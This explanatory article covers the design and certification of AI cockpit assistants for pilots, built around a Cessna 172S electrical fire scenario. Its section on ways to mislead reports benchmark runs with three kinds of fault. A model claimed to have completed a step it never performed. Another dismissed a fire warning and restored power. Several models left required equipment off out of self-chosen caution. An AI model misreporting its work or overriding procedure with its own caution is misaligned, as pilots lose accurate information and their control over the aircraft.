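# Designing AI assistants for pilots that verify sources, escalate and abstain

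## What a pilot's AI assistant does and how it can mislead

An AI assistant for pilots uses aircraft manuals, operating procedures and data about the flight to answer a pilot's questions or offer advice. The crew reads or hears its output and decides what to do, and the assistant does not operate the aircraft. Many assistants now rely on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces fluent text whether or not the facts in it are right. Designers therefore try to make the system check its sources, bring open questions to the pilot, and give no answer when the evidence is too weak.

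### Crew roles and documents

Airline crews divide the work of a flight between two roles. The pilot flying controls the flight path. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations, and handles other tasks such as running checklists. The captain may take either role and keeps legal authority over the flight either way. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models in a simulated cockpit, gives the model the monitoring role and leaves the flight path to a human captain. That role also suits a pilot's assistant, since most questions about systems and procedures arise there. In a light aircraft with one pilot, though, the same person does both jobs, and any attention given to a screen is taken away from flying. The helicopter magazine HeliOps expects AI search tools to be particularly useful in single-pilot flying, but warns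 that excessive use will distract the pilot.

The main document for a light aircraft is the Pilot's Operating Handbook (POH), the manufacturer's book of limits and procedures for the type. Airline crews have a Quick Reference Handbook (QRH), a set of checklists for abnormal and emergency situations. Operators also write condensed checklists. Thrust Flight's *Cessna 172SP Quick Reference* (2024), for example, is a flight school's checklist that students use alongside the POH, and it includes an entry for electrical fire. Many crews carry these documents on an electronic flight bag (EFB), a tablet or installed display that also has calculation tools. An assistant would usually run on the EFB.

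A handbook's emergency section starts with short checklists, whose bold items pilots must know by heart. The "amplified" procedures that follow contain explanations that the manufacturer does not expect anyone to look up during an emergency. A pilot with a search tool could look them up, because the tool can retrieve a sentence from these procedures as fast as a line from a checklist.

### How a language model answers from documents

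A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, without looking up facts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step. Software splits the document library into passages and indexes them in advance. When a pilot types a question, a search program picks the few passages that match it most closely in wording or meaning. The model receives these passages with the question and an instruction to answer from them, then writes a reply, normally with a citation for each passage it used. The search can pick the wrong passage, and the model can write something that the right passage does not support, so a citation alone is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

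### What exists in 2026

Manual search is the most developed function. Web Manuals, a company that hosts operators' manuals in digital form, launched a search tool called Amelia in April 2024. In an example from the magazine HeliOps, one flight management system (FMS) fails while a crew is taxiing out in poor visibility. A pilot types "Can I take off with one FMS?" and gets an answer from the operator's minimum equipment list, which sets out the equipment that may be out of order at departure. Web Manuals' chief technical officer, Richard Sandström, told the magazine that Amelia never answers without three citations from the operator's documents, and that pilots should still read the cited text. These claims come from the vendor, and HeliOps gives no figure for how often the answers are right.

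Airbus has also announced plans in this area. It signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May 2026, and an Airbus specialist has since named documentation and pilot assistance as the first intended applications (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*).

ForeFlight is well known for weather and flight planning, but its new agents (AI programs that work through a task in several steps) do work for an airline's operations staff and don't give advice in the cockpit. According to Daleo (2026), in *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight*, Jeppesen ForeFlight unveiled the first three in October 2026. They help crew members trade trips, help planners build rosters, and recommend responses to disruptions. Customers in commercial aviation can already deploy them, and a wider rollout is expected by 2027. Ryan (2026), in *Jeppesen ForeFlight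 Expands AI Into Airline Operations*, reports plans for business and military versions.

A feature closer to the pilot turns controllers' instructions into text as they speak. Jeppesen ForeFlight and Archer Aviation have only begun to build it into the ForeFlight Mobile app, as Daleo (2026) reports in *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile*. Research shows more clearly what a weather and planning assistant would need. The models in AeroCopilotBench could call up airport weather reports, forecasts, winds aloft, notices to pilots, and weight and performance data, all held fixed for the experiment.

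FOR-DEC AI is meant to help pilots with decisions such as whether and where to divert. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, designed it to organize operational information, compare options and point out uncertainty, while the pilot makes the decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose it as one of 10 finalists from 50 entries for a competition in Cologne in September 2026, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Its selection shows that a demonstration exists, but the system is still a long way from airline service. EASA's AI rules, which would cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, are still proposals.

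Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counts more than a dozen companies developing AI products for the cockpit, including some for airliners and military aircraft. Much of the development is in general aviation (private and light commercial flying), where some products are already on the market. Siff describes three products with different functions. PlaneDNA digitizes and analyzes maintenance records. Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to spot collision hazards. Merlin Pilot offers a "virtual safety pilot", and its maker intends it to fly autonomously one day, at which point it would no longer be an assistant.

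Of the four functions, emergency guidance from a language model has the most at stake and is the least advanced. The best material on it comes from simulators such as AeroCopilotBench. Business operators seem to accept this limit. AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026) reports that AI delivers results for them, but that nobody should trust it with anything that demands certainty.

### An electrical fire in a Cessna 172S

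Suppose a Cessna 172S, a single-engine light aircraft, is in cruise with one pilot aboard, who smells burning insulation. That smell is usually the first sign of an electrical fire, according to Cessna's 2007 handbook for the 172S with screen-based Nav III avionics and the GFC 700 autopilot.

The checklist has fourteen steps. The first seven deprive the fire of electricity and air:

- The pilot switches off the standby battery, then the master switch, which disconnects the alternator and the main battery.
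- Next come the cabin vents, heat and air, all closed to avoid drafts, and the fire extinguisher if there is one.
- Both avionics buses (the circuits that feed the radios and screens) go off, and then every other switch except the magnetos, which supply the engine's ignition.

Steps 8 and 9 let outside air back in, and Cessna permits them only "when sure that fire is completely extinguished". Steps 10 to 14 restore electrical power. The pilot checks the circuit breakers without resetting any that have opened, turns the master switch on, arms the standby battery, and switches on the two avionics buses one after the other.

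The pilot may take those last five steps only if the fire is out and the flight needs electrical power to reach the nearest suitable airport or landing area. Boldmethod, a publisher of flight-training material, explains that restoring power can reignite the fire, and the pilot may not notice right away. In clear weather with an airport nearby, the best choice may be to continue without electrical power, using a mobile phone to call air traffic control and a tablet to navigate. In cloud, the pilot may have to accept the risk of restoring power.

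An assistant can help with the question of need because it may have the aircraft's position, the weather, the time of sunset and the distance to the nearest runway. It is much less able to tell whether the fire is out. The evidence for that is smell, smoke and heat in the cabin, and the checklist mentions no sensor or warning light that would show it. Once the pilot has followed the procedure and turned off the standby battery, master switch and avionics buses, an assistant that takes its data from the aircraft's systems receives nothing more. One that runs on a tablet's own battery stays on, but it cannot smell the cabin. An assistant also cannot infer from a completed checklist that the fire is out, since Cessna writes only that the procedure "should result in the elimination of the fire".

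Suppose the pilot now asks, "Can I turn the master switch back on?" The right answer is yes, following steps 10 to 14, if the fire is out and the aircraft is surrounded by cloud, but no if a wire is still smoldering behind the panel. The aircraft, the handbook page and the wording of the question are the same in both cases, so even a perfect library of documents would not help the assistant choose between them.

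### Five ways to mislead

The same fire illustrates each way an assistant can mislead a pilot. These ways differ most in how much a pilot gains by opening the cited page.

An assistant can invent facts. A model asked what speed to fly during an electrical fire might well reply "100 knots". Cessna gives that speed for an engine fire, where a faster glide can help put out the flames, but gives no speed for an electrical fire. A pilot who has time to open the handbook will catch this error. Models also invent events. In some of the failed runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model finished by reporting that it had completed a step it had never carried out.

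Answers for the wrong aircraft variant are harder to catch, because the page is real. The electrical fire checklist for the older Cessna 172P starts with the master switch and has no step for a standby battery. A pilot who followed it in a 172S might miss the standby battery switch, which the 172S checklist puts first, because only a general instruction to turn off all other switches would cover it. If the standby battery stays armed with the master switch off, it can keep powering the essential bus, the circuit for the most important instruments. Cessna suggests this after an alternator failure to spare the main battery, but during an electrical fire it could keep the faulty circuit live.

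Knowing that the aircraft is a 172S does not settle which handbook applies either. The handbook for the earlier Nav I and Nav II avionics, which Cessna (1998) published separately, covers serial numbers 172S8001 to 172S10431, while Nav III coverage starts at 172S9810. The two ranges overlap by 622 serial numbers, and for those aircraft only the equipment in the panel shows which handbook is right. According to Civil Air Patrol's *CAP Cessna 172S Introduction*, the vast majority of 172S aircraft have the G1000, the display system of the Nav III package. An assistant that assumes a G1000 will therefore nearly always be right, which makes the exceptions easy to miss.

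An outdated revision can go unnoticed even on closer inspection. Cessna's *Pilot's Operating Handbook and FAA Approved Airplane Flight Manual* (1998) explains to owners that a handbook consists of its original issue plus all later revisions, and stays current only if somebody inserts each new revision. Readers can find the revision level in the part number.

Cessna also issues "information manuals", copies for general use that it does not keep current and does not accept as substitutes for the official handbook. The October 2006 revision of Cessna's *172S NAV III Skyhawk SP Information Manual* (2005) has "Serials 172S9810 and On" on its cover. On a later copy, the range ends at 172S10655 and omits three numbers within it. An assistant with only the older copy in its library would match it to aircraft 172S10700, for example. The pilot could open the citation, find a genuine Cessna page and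 compare the serial number with the cover without discovering that the manual is the wrong one for the aircraft.

An assistant can also misapply a correct passage. AeroCopilotBench gives an example from a simulated 172S whose software can report an "ELECTRICAL FIRE" warning. One model, deepseek-v4-pro, left the standby battery armed because that seemed right for normal operation, so the simulated fire never went out. Five later checks all returned the warning. The model attributed this to a light that might stay on until someone reset the system. It then opened the vents and restored the master switch and both avionics buses. Cessna's checklist includes each of those actions, but the condition for taking them was not met. Another model, qwen3.7-max, dismissed the same warning as "likely a latched warning from the event".

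Models can also make the opposite error. In tasks where the procedure called for power, three of the four models whose reasoning Yuan and colleagues studied closely sometimes left equipment off after the fire was out because they judged isolation safer. These models worked from memory, without the handbook's text, and moved the switches themselves, so the runs are weak evidence about an advisory tool with a good library. Retrieval would probably have supplied the missing battery step, but it would not have shown whether a fire was still burning. Here the model had a direct warning that the real checklist never mentions.

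A pilot can also take an assistant's silence for reassurance. For example, an assistant might monitor the electrical readings and raise an alert when one looks abnormal. A pilot who notices a faint smell but sees no alert might decide that it is nothing. But the assistant can't detect smells, so its silence is no evidence of whether there is a fire, and the pilot has no cited source to check. The danger is greater after the pilot restores power, because a reignited fire may go unnoticed for a while and the pilot may take the lack of alerts as confirmation that all is well. Researchers consider this a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or to miss what it fails to report. Measuring how strong the bias is with a given assistant requires trials with pilots.

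### Abstention, escalation and refusal

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of non-answer that look alike on the screen. A model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, perhaps because evidence is missing or because the question rests on a false premise or omits something essential. It refuses when a request is harmful or forbidden, even though it may be able to answer.

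For a pilot's assistant, abstention means giving no answer because the evidence is too weak, and telling the pilot so. If the library holds no approved handbook for the aircraft's serial number, the assistant should abstain from giving fire steps. An assistant that shows nothing has not abstained, and it leaves the pilot with the silence described above. Refusal on policy grounds does not depend on the evidence. An operator might forbid its assistant to give any emergency checklist in flight, and the assistant would then decline even with the correct page in its library. A pilot needs to know which has happened, because the handbook within reach may contain the answer the assistant refused to give, while an abstention means the assistant's own sources may be no use.

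Escalation means bringing a problem or an open question to the pilot's attention for a decision. An assistant can escalate without being asked, for example when it detects that the weather at the destination is getting worse. It can also escalate when it abstains. If the pilot asks about the master switch during the fire, a well-designed assistant would show steps 10 to 14 with both conditions above them, state that it cannot tell whether the fire is out, and ask the pilot to judge that before touching the switch.

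## Choosing the assistant's function and its route to approval

An assistant's function mostly determines how hard it is to approve, so the designer has to settle the function first. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly suggests that they ask applicants for the intended function, operational limits, human role and evidence before discussing approval routes in detail.

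An assistant's function can determine whether it has a plausible route into an airline cockpit. As of December 2026, a checklist finder, which displays the checklist that a pilot asks for, has such a route. A diversion adviser, which recommends an airport when the flight cannot or should not continue to its destination, mostly does not, even though a company could build both with the same language model on the same tablet.

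### Writing the function in one sentence

Authorities judge a system against the function its maker declares. Stating that function in a single sentence is useful because each verb adds something to test. For the finder, the designer might write, "When the pilot names a procedure, the system displays the matching page of the approved handbook for this aircraft." For the adviser, the sentence might be, "When the pilot asks, the system recommends one airport for a diversion and gives its reasons."

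The finder shows either the right page or the wrong one. The adviser's recommendation is a judgment on which two experienced captains may differ, so the designer also has to define what makes a recommendation wrong. Recommending a closed airport or one whose runway is too short is obviously wrong. Leaving out a nearer airport with better weather is probably wrong too, but the designer has to decide how much nearer and how much better it must be.

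A vague description of the assistant's function, such as "the system answers pilots' questions", makes approval much harder because the designer would have to assess the worst possible answer to anything a pilot might type, including a question about the master switch during an electrical fire.

EASA also wants authorities to ask what the system is not intended for. The finder's forbidden uses would include diagnosing a smell and judging whether a fire is out. After an electrical fire, the pilot may restore power only if the flight needs it. If the adviser recommends a more distant airport, perhaps for its longer runway, that recommendation alone could create the need. Its designer should make it show which airports the pilot can reach without electrical power, and forbid any recommendation that relies on an unstated assumption that power will be restored.

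Listing these exclusions in a user guide achieves little if the text box accepts any request, so the software has to enforce them as well. Enforcement is easier for the finder because it can reject every request that does not match a procedure in the handbook.

### Declaring the operational domain

The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the designer intends the system to work. EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) describes what the agency expects to require of AI in aviation. It distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from a more detailed "operational design domain" for the part that contains the AI, but doesn't specify how to document either one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a set of procedures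 and a standard table format for doing so.

The finder's table would be short, listing the serial numbers covered, the avionics, the handbook revision and the language of the request. Avionics needs its own line because the serial ranges of the two 172S handbooks overlap. The table should also record that the library is stored on the tablet, which lets the finder work without an internet connection or aircraft power.

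The adviser needs many more lines, including the region its airport data covers, the oldest weather report it may use, and where it gets the aircraft's position and fuel state. The last of these matters in the electrical fire, because once the pilot has cut the power, an adviser that gets its data from the aircraft is outside its domain just when the pilot most wants an airport. The designer could declare a second mode that uses the tablet's own satellite position and the last known fuel quantity, but that mode would need its own tests.

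A table works well for quantities that have a lowest and a highest value, such as visibility or runway length, but a pilot's wording has no such range. The designer of a language-model assistant can limit the documents, the topics and the length of a request, but cannot list every way of asking. It is also hard for the user to notice when a request falls outside the assistant's domain. *Navigating the Runway*, from the training magazine Halldale, reports pilots' concerns about EASA's proposals. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told the magazine that an AI system at the edge of its domain may stop answering or offer made-up solutions without telling the user.

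### Classifying a wrong answer and a missing one

Engineers next ask what happens if the function fails and sort the effects into five classes. Each class has a probability target and a development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously the developer must work. The table gives the usual values from FAA and EASA guidance for airliners, alongside the FAA's targets for a light single-engine aircraft.

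| Failure condition | Effect on the flight | Airliner target, per flight hour | Light single target, per flight hour | Airliner DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | None | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | C |
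| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | A |

For an aircraft like the 172S, the FAA's advisory circular AC 23.1309-1E (2011) also lowers the assurance levels, so even a catastrophic failure condition calls for no more than level C.

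The probability targets suit parts that wear out. A software mistake is present from the first day and appears whenever the inputs that trigger it occur, so engineers normally rely on the DAL instead of giving it a failure rate. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has no objectives at level E, 26 at level D, 62 at C and 71 at A. Among the levels that have objectives, the largest increase is from D to C.

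Testing a language model produces a percentage of wrong answers, so its errors look like a rate. Suppose airline crews ask for diversion advice once in 200 flight hours and one recommendation in 100 is wrong. They would then receive one wrong recommendation in 20,000 hours, five times the target for a major failure condition. To meet the target, the assistant could make no more than one error in 500 recommendations. An assistant that made one error in 100 would also meet it if crews caught nine errors in ten, but somebody would have to measure in trials how many errors crews catch.

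Even then, the arithmetic holds only if errors are independent. If the model misreads a certain kind of fog forecast, every crew in the region may get the same bad advice on the same evening. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a 2025 paper that draws on discussions within the industry's standards group for AI, addresses the general problem of connecting safety targets to a model's measured performance.

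The designer has to classify a missing answer separately from a wrong one. If the finder returns nothing during the electrical fire, the pilot still knows the bold items by heart and has the handbook within reach. The pilot loses some time and has extra work, so the effect is minor. That classification holds only while the handbook stays in the cockpit. If an operator removes it because the assistant works so well, the safety assessment changes.

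Showing a wrong page, such as the 172P's electrical fire checklist in a different variant, is more serious because it could leave a faulty circuit live. Without other protection, the effect in a single-pilot aircraft in cloud could be hazardous or worse. The designer can argue that the effect is "minor" if the pilot has already done the memory items and the software checks the aircraft variant before showing a page. An authority would have to accept both arguments.

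When the adviser gives no recommendation, pilots choose an airport as they do now, and the effect is again minor. The effect of a wrong recommendation is probably major in an airliner, where two pilots and a dispatcher can check it. It could be hazardous for the pilot of the 172S, who has no working radio and is flying toward a fogged-in airport. Engineers have to classify the worst credible case inside the declared domain, and the adviser's designer can hardly exclude emergencies from that domain, since they are a main reason for diverting.

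### Three routes to approval

#### An electronic flight bag application

Flight-bag software has the lightest approval route, but only functions whose failure does little harm qualify. The FAA's Advisory Circular 120-76D (2017) recognizes Type A applications, whose failure has no safety effect, and Type B applications, whose failure has at most a minor effect. US airlines still need FAA authorization for their flight-bag programs.

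The EU's air operations regulation (965/2012) has almost the same two types. It classifies applications by the effects of misuse as well as malfunction, so the designer must also consider what happens when pilots use the finder for something on the forbidden list. A Type B application may not replace or duplicate any system that airworthiness, airspace or operating rules require. Commercial air transport operators need approval for Type B applications. To get it, they must assess the risks, evaluate the interface against human-factors principles, and set up a system for administering the flight bag and training its users.

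The finder fits Type B if the argument for "minor" holds. The adviser does not fit, because the effect of a wrong recommendation is major or worse. The adviser's designer could narrow its function to listing every airport within reach, with distance, runway length and latest weather, and leave the choice to the pilot. The resulting product would be much less ambitious and would hardly need a language model.

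A US pilot flying a 172S for pleasure can generally use a flight-bag application without FAA authorization, under the separate guidance in AC 91-78. The pilot could therefore rely on the assistant with smoke in the cockpit before any authority has examined it. A responsible developer would still do the same classification, but this route includes no check that it was done well.

#### Equipment installed in the aircraft

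An installed system can use aircraft data directly, and the rules allow it to perform functions with more serious failure conditions. But the applicant must certify it as part of the aircraft's design and develop it to the DAL that the safety assessment requires, which would be at least C for an airliner's diversion adviser.

Current avionics also have little memory for a language model. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the latest GE Aerospace flight management computers have 512 megabytes. A small language model with a billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about twice that, so an installed assistant would need new hardware, which the applicant would also have to certify.

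#### A tool used only on the ground

EASA suggests that a tool used by an approved organization may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify everything it produces. If the organization relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

One example is a language-model program that proposes hazard scenarios from incident reports. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) places it at EASA's lowest level of AI assistance, because an expert reviews and accepts every output before it enters any document used for certification.

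The ground route is a realistic start for the diversion adviser. Before departure, it could propose diversion airports for each part of the flight, a dispatcher could check every one against current data, and the crew could carry the resulting list. The dispatcher has to actually check each airport. If a busy dispatcher approves forty airports with one click, the airline is relying on the model, regardless of its written procedures.

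### EASA's levels of AI

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it has over decisions and actions. In Issue 02, Level 1 means that the user makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 1A, "human augmentation", covers help with getting and understanding information. Level 1B is "cognitive assistance in decision and action selection".

At Level 2, the system may select actions and carry them out automatically, while the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 2A (cooperation), the system works toward the user's goal under the user's direction. At Level 2B (collaboration), the user and the system pursue a shared goal and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. Level 3 gives the system full authority, so it is outside the scope of a pilot's assistant.

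A diversion adviser belongs at Level 1B because it helps the pilot choose an airport, by comparing the options and proposing one, but the pilot still decides and flies the aircraft. Explaining its reasons does not change its level. If it loaded the new route into the flight management system without the pilot, it would be at least Level 2A. A system that replanned continuously during the emergency and divided tasks with the pilot would approach 2B.

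The finder is classified as 1A when a pilot asks for "electrical fire in flight". If the pilot types "I smell burning" and the finder picks the checklist, it is helping to select an action, and an authority could reasonably classify it as 1B. Designers may add this feature late in a project without noticing that it can change the classification.

These levels are separate from the DAL. A 1B adviser for choosing crew meals has the same authority as a 1B adviser for diversions, but the consequences of an error are very different. A practical reason to stay at Level 1 is that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, according to what Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale. The European Cockpit Association warned against rules that might seem to grant an AI system even limited operational authority.

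### What EASA would accept, and what it has proposed

In Issue 02, EASA set the first limits on how critical an AI function may be. For supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labeled with the right answer, it will at first accept no AI parts containing software or hardware items at DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, it will accept only DAL D. EASA explains that operational experience is limited and it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. The limits are not binding, but EASA can apply the paper's contents to an individual certification project.

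A language model fits neither description well. Its initial training uses unlabeled text, and developers then usually add labeled examples and reinforcement learning (rewards for good output). EASA groups language models with "hybrid AI", which combines several techniques, and left hybrid AI outside the scope of Issue 02. An applicant reasoning by analogy could hope for DAL C but should probably plan for DAL D, which would be enough for the finder but not for an airliner's diversion adviser.

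The agency's first proposal for actual rules is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on November 10, 2025. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on the drone regulation site 120magl, the notice covers Levels 1 and 2 and classifies hazards from H1 (involving deaths) to H5 (no impact). Each system then gets an assurance level from AL2 to AL6, depending on the risk.

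The exclusions matter more here. According to 120magl, the notice leaves out systems that could fail catastrophically, systems that keep learning in service, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact. Waller's EASA presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, still gives language models as an example of hybrid AI. A language-model diversion adviser could therefore fall outside the proposed rules, depending on where EASA draws the line for "high". Its developer would still need certification but would have no agreed way to get it.

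EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on June 3, 2026, and invited comments until August 12. The agency's announcement (EASA, 2026) lists the additions as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, reports that the new issue also covers language models and would let developers use off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance. This is the first realistic route to approval for an assistant built on a commercial model, though it is still only a draft.

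mefby also describes a possible concession for systems with a "net safety benefit". If an applicant demonstrates that the AI makes operations safer overall, EASA could reduce the required assurance level by one step. A dedicated board would decide, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. The adviser's designer might hope to go from C to D in this way. To do so, they would need evidence that crews with the adviser choose better airports than crews without it, including on the occasions when the adviser is wrong.

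A second rulemaking proposal is supposed to connect these general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation, including the operations regulation, which contains the flight-bag rules relevant to the finder. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that this proposal would follow in 2026. In September 2026, Ryan described the agency as still moving toward these domain-specific requirements. EASA's own list of recent work from that month includes the first notice and Proposed Issue 03 but no second notice, so designers should treat the second proposal as pending.

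### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act applies to aircraft equipment mostly indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation (2018/1139). The amendment requires the European Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI (Chapter III, Section 2) when it adopts certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to them.

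A developer therefore meets the Act through EASA's certification process, without a separate AI approval for the same equipment. The phrase "take into account" leaves EASA some freedom to express a requirement in aviation terms. For instance, human oversight becomes human-factors objectives for the cockpit.

The original Article 108 covered airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but not flight operations, where the flight-bag rules are. However, EASA has written its general framework so that it can extend to other areas later. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to changes that simplify the AI Act. An applicant should work from the amended text of both laws.

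### The FAA's position and the industry standard

The FAA has given less detail. Its main statement, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance, Version I* (2024), sets out principles but no binding requirements. The agency wants to work within existing aviation rules, begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. It treats AI as a tool and warns against describing it as if it were a person, so responsibility stays with people and organizations. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A language model with frozen parameters counts as learned, at least until its supplier replaces it with a new version.

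The FAA roadmap has no counterpart to EASA's limits by DAL. A US applicant for installed equipment therefore has more room to argue but less idea of what the FAA will accept, because the agency has to settle the AI-specific questions project by project. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) still cites version I of the roadmap alongside EASA's June 2026 proposal.

Both agencies are waiting for the same technical standard for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. A joint working group is writing it for SAE, as ARP6983, and for its European counterpart EUROCAE, as ED-324. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), EASA will probably recognize it as a means of compliance, which would give applicants an agreed way to show they meet the rules. The standard reuses much of DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254.

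On October 2, 2026, the working group's page still listed the standard as a draft, with publication due on December 31, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). The standard would help developers who train their own models for a defined task. It would probably help much less with a general language model, because of how engineers assure ordinary software.

### Why a language model fits software assurance badly

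Under DO-178C, a team starts with what the software must do and refines it into detailed requirements, then into code. Every requirement has code that implements it and tests that check it. The team also traces the code back to the requirements to find any code without one, which is a possible unintended function. At DAL C and above, the team must show that the tests exercised every statement in the code.

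None of this reveals much about a language model. Its code is fairly short and performs the same kinds of calculation for every question, so a handful of questions may exercise nearly all of it. The model's behavior comes from billions of parameters, and engineers cannot identify which ones implement a requirement such as "show the electrical fire checklist for the 172S", or which ones serve no requirement. Most of what a general model has learned, from poetry to cooking, is irrelevant to finding checklists.

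EASA's approach to machine learning, "learning assurance", moves the burden of proof from the code to the training data and the evidence that the model works on new cases. mefby explains that the operational domain then replaces traceability. The developer cannot show which rule produced an output, but can show that it occurred within conditions the system was built and tested for.

This works reasonably well for a camera that recognizes runway signs. Christensen and colleagues list this use among those that researchers have shown to be compatible with conventional assurance processes up to DAL C. But a company that buys a general language model did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect it, and the range of possible questions has no clear limit. Testing alone cannot make up for this, because no finite set of tests covers a very large input space.

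### Can a conventional checker carry the safety case?

Developers can reasonably reply that, if nobody can assure the model, they can put ordinary software around it that is developed to the required DAL and blocks every unacceptable output. The authority would then approve that software and treat the model as an untrusted source of suggestions.

The clearest success of this kind comes from collision avoidance. A table can store the best maneuver for each encounter between two aircraft, but it is too big for current avionics. Christensen and colleagues trained small neural networks to reproduce simplified versions of such tables, compared the networks with the tables at every entry, and stored the entries the networks got wrong. In flight, conventional software would check this list of exceptions first and use the network only if it found nothing. In the best designs, the networks alone matched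 at least 97% of the data. Adding the list of exceptions brings the match to 100%, and the network and list together take up far less memory than the full table.

That guarantee depends on having the complete table. The table is the specification, so the researchers know the right answer at every point on its grid and can test them all. They need a separate argument for inputs between those points. A pilot's assistant that answers free-form questions has no such table, so its developer has no list of right answers from which to find the exceptions.

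For the finder, though, a designer can build something close to one, because the handbook contains a limited number of checklists. The language model only has to match the pilot's words to a checklist's identifier. Conventional software can then confirm that the checklist belongs to this aircraft and to the current revision, and display the stored page exactly as Cessna wrote it, so the pilot never sees text written by the model. This design keeps invented speeds and pages from the 172P from reaching the pilot, provided that the library and the aircraft's identity are correct.

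The one error the checker cannot catch is a wrong choice of checklist. If the pilot asks for the electrical fire checklist and the model selects the one for an engine fire, the page is still approved, current and right for the aircraft. Only the pilot knows which was wanted. The finder should therefore show the title prominently and, for short or ambiguous requests, offer two or three titles to choose from. An ordinary menu would probably do just as well for a pilot who knows the procedure's name.

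The diversion adviser is harder to protect. Conventional software can check that the recommended airport is open, within range and long enough to land on, and that its reported weather is above the required minimum. It can withhold a recommendation that fails these checks, and a missing recommendation has only a minor effect. But it cannot detect that the model has overlooked a better airport ten miles away unless it also works out the full list of suitable airports. In that case, the conventional software does most of the safety-critical work, and the model only ranks the list and explains it. The checker also has to be independent of the model in practice. If both use the same two-hour-old weather report, both will approve an airport where fog has since reduced visibility below the minimum.

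EASA's rules limit the argument further. Aircraft designers can often develop one part of a system to a lower DAL if an independent part protects against its failure. Issue 02 does not allow such reductions for items inside an AI constituent, which contains the model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Under that guidance, a strong checker may prevent the failure but does not by itself justify a lower assurance level for the model. The concession for a net safety benefit in Proposed Issue 03 might relax this restriction if it is kept in the final version.

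It is better to remove the dangerous part of the function from the model than to argue about the model's DAL. The finder's model would only choose a title, which gives the finder a credible case as a Type B flight-bag application. In the adviser, conventional software would produce and order the list of airports, and the model, if used at all, would only put the pilot's request into a form the software can process. Letting the model write the explanation freely is also risky, because a fluent reason for choosing the second airport on the list can persuade a tired pilot as effectively as a recommendation.

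## Building the approved document library and searching it

A checklist finder that displays only stored pages is no safer than its library. The library matters just as much for an assistant that writes its own answers. Without handbook text, several of the models Yuan and colleagues tested made the same kinds of error, giving actions that make sense for aircraft in general but conflict with the handbook for the type.

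### Which document governs

The designer has to decide which sources count as authority, and for what, before any software searches them.

| Source | What it settles | What can change or override it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight manual (part of the POH in a 172S) | Limits and procedures for the aircraft as built | A supplement, a temporary revision or an airworthiness directive (a binding safety order) |
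| Supplement | Limits and procedures for added or modified equipment | Its own later revisions, or a directive |
| Temporary revision | Corrections to particular pages | Its removal instructions |
| Operator procedures | How this operator's crews fly | The flight manual's limits and aviation law |
| Minimum equipment list | Whether the aircraft may depart with an item out of order | The flight manual's limitations and emergency procedures |
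| Notice to pilots | Temporary changes to airports, airspace and navigation aids | A later notice, or its end time |
| Weather report | Conditions at one place and time | A newer report |

A supplement outranks the basic manual only on the matters it covers. FTC, which operates two modified Cessna 172Ms, warns its pilots that the original manual's data "will be inaccurate" because the aircraft have different engines and other upgrades. The correct figures are in the supplements. Operators' own guides usually rank below both. Civil Air Patrol Texas Wing's *Cessna 172S Introduction* describes itself as reference material and gives precedence to the POH, federal regulations and the organization's regulations.

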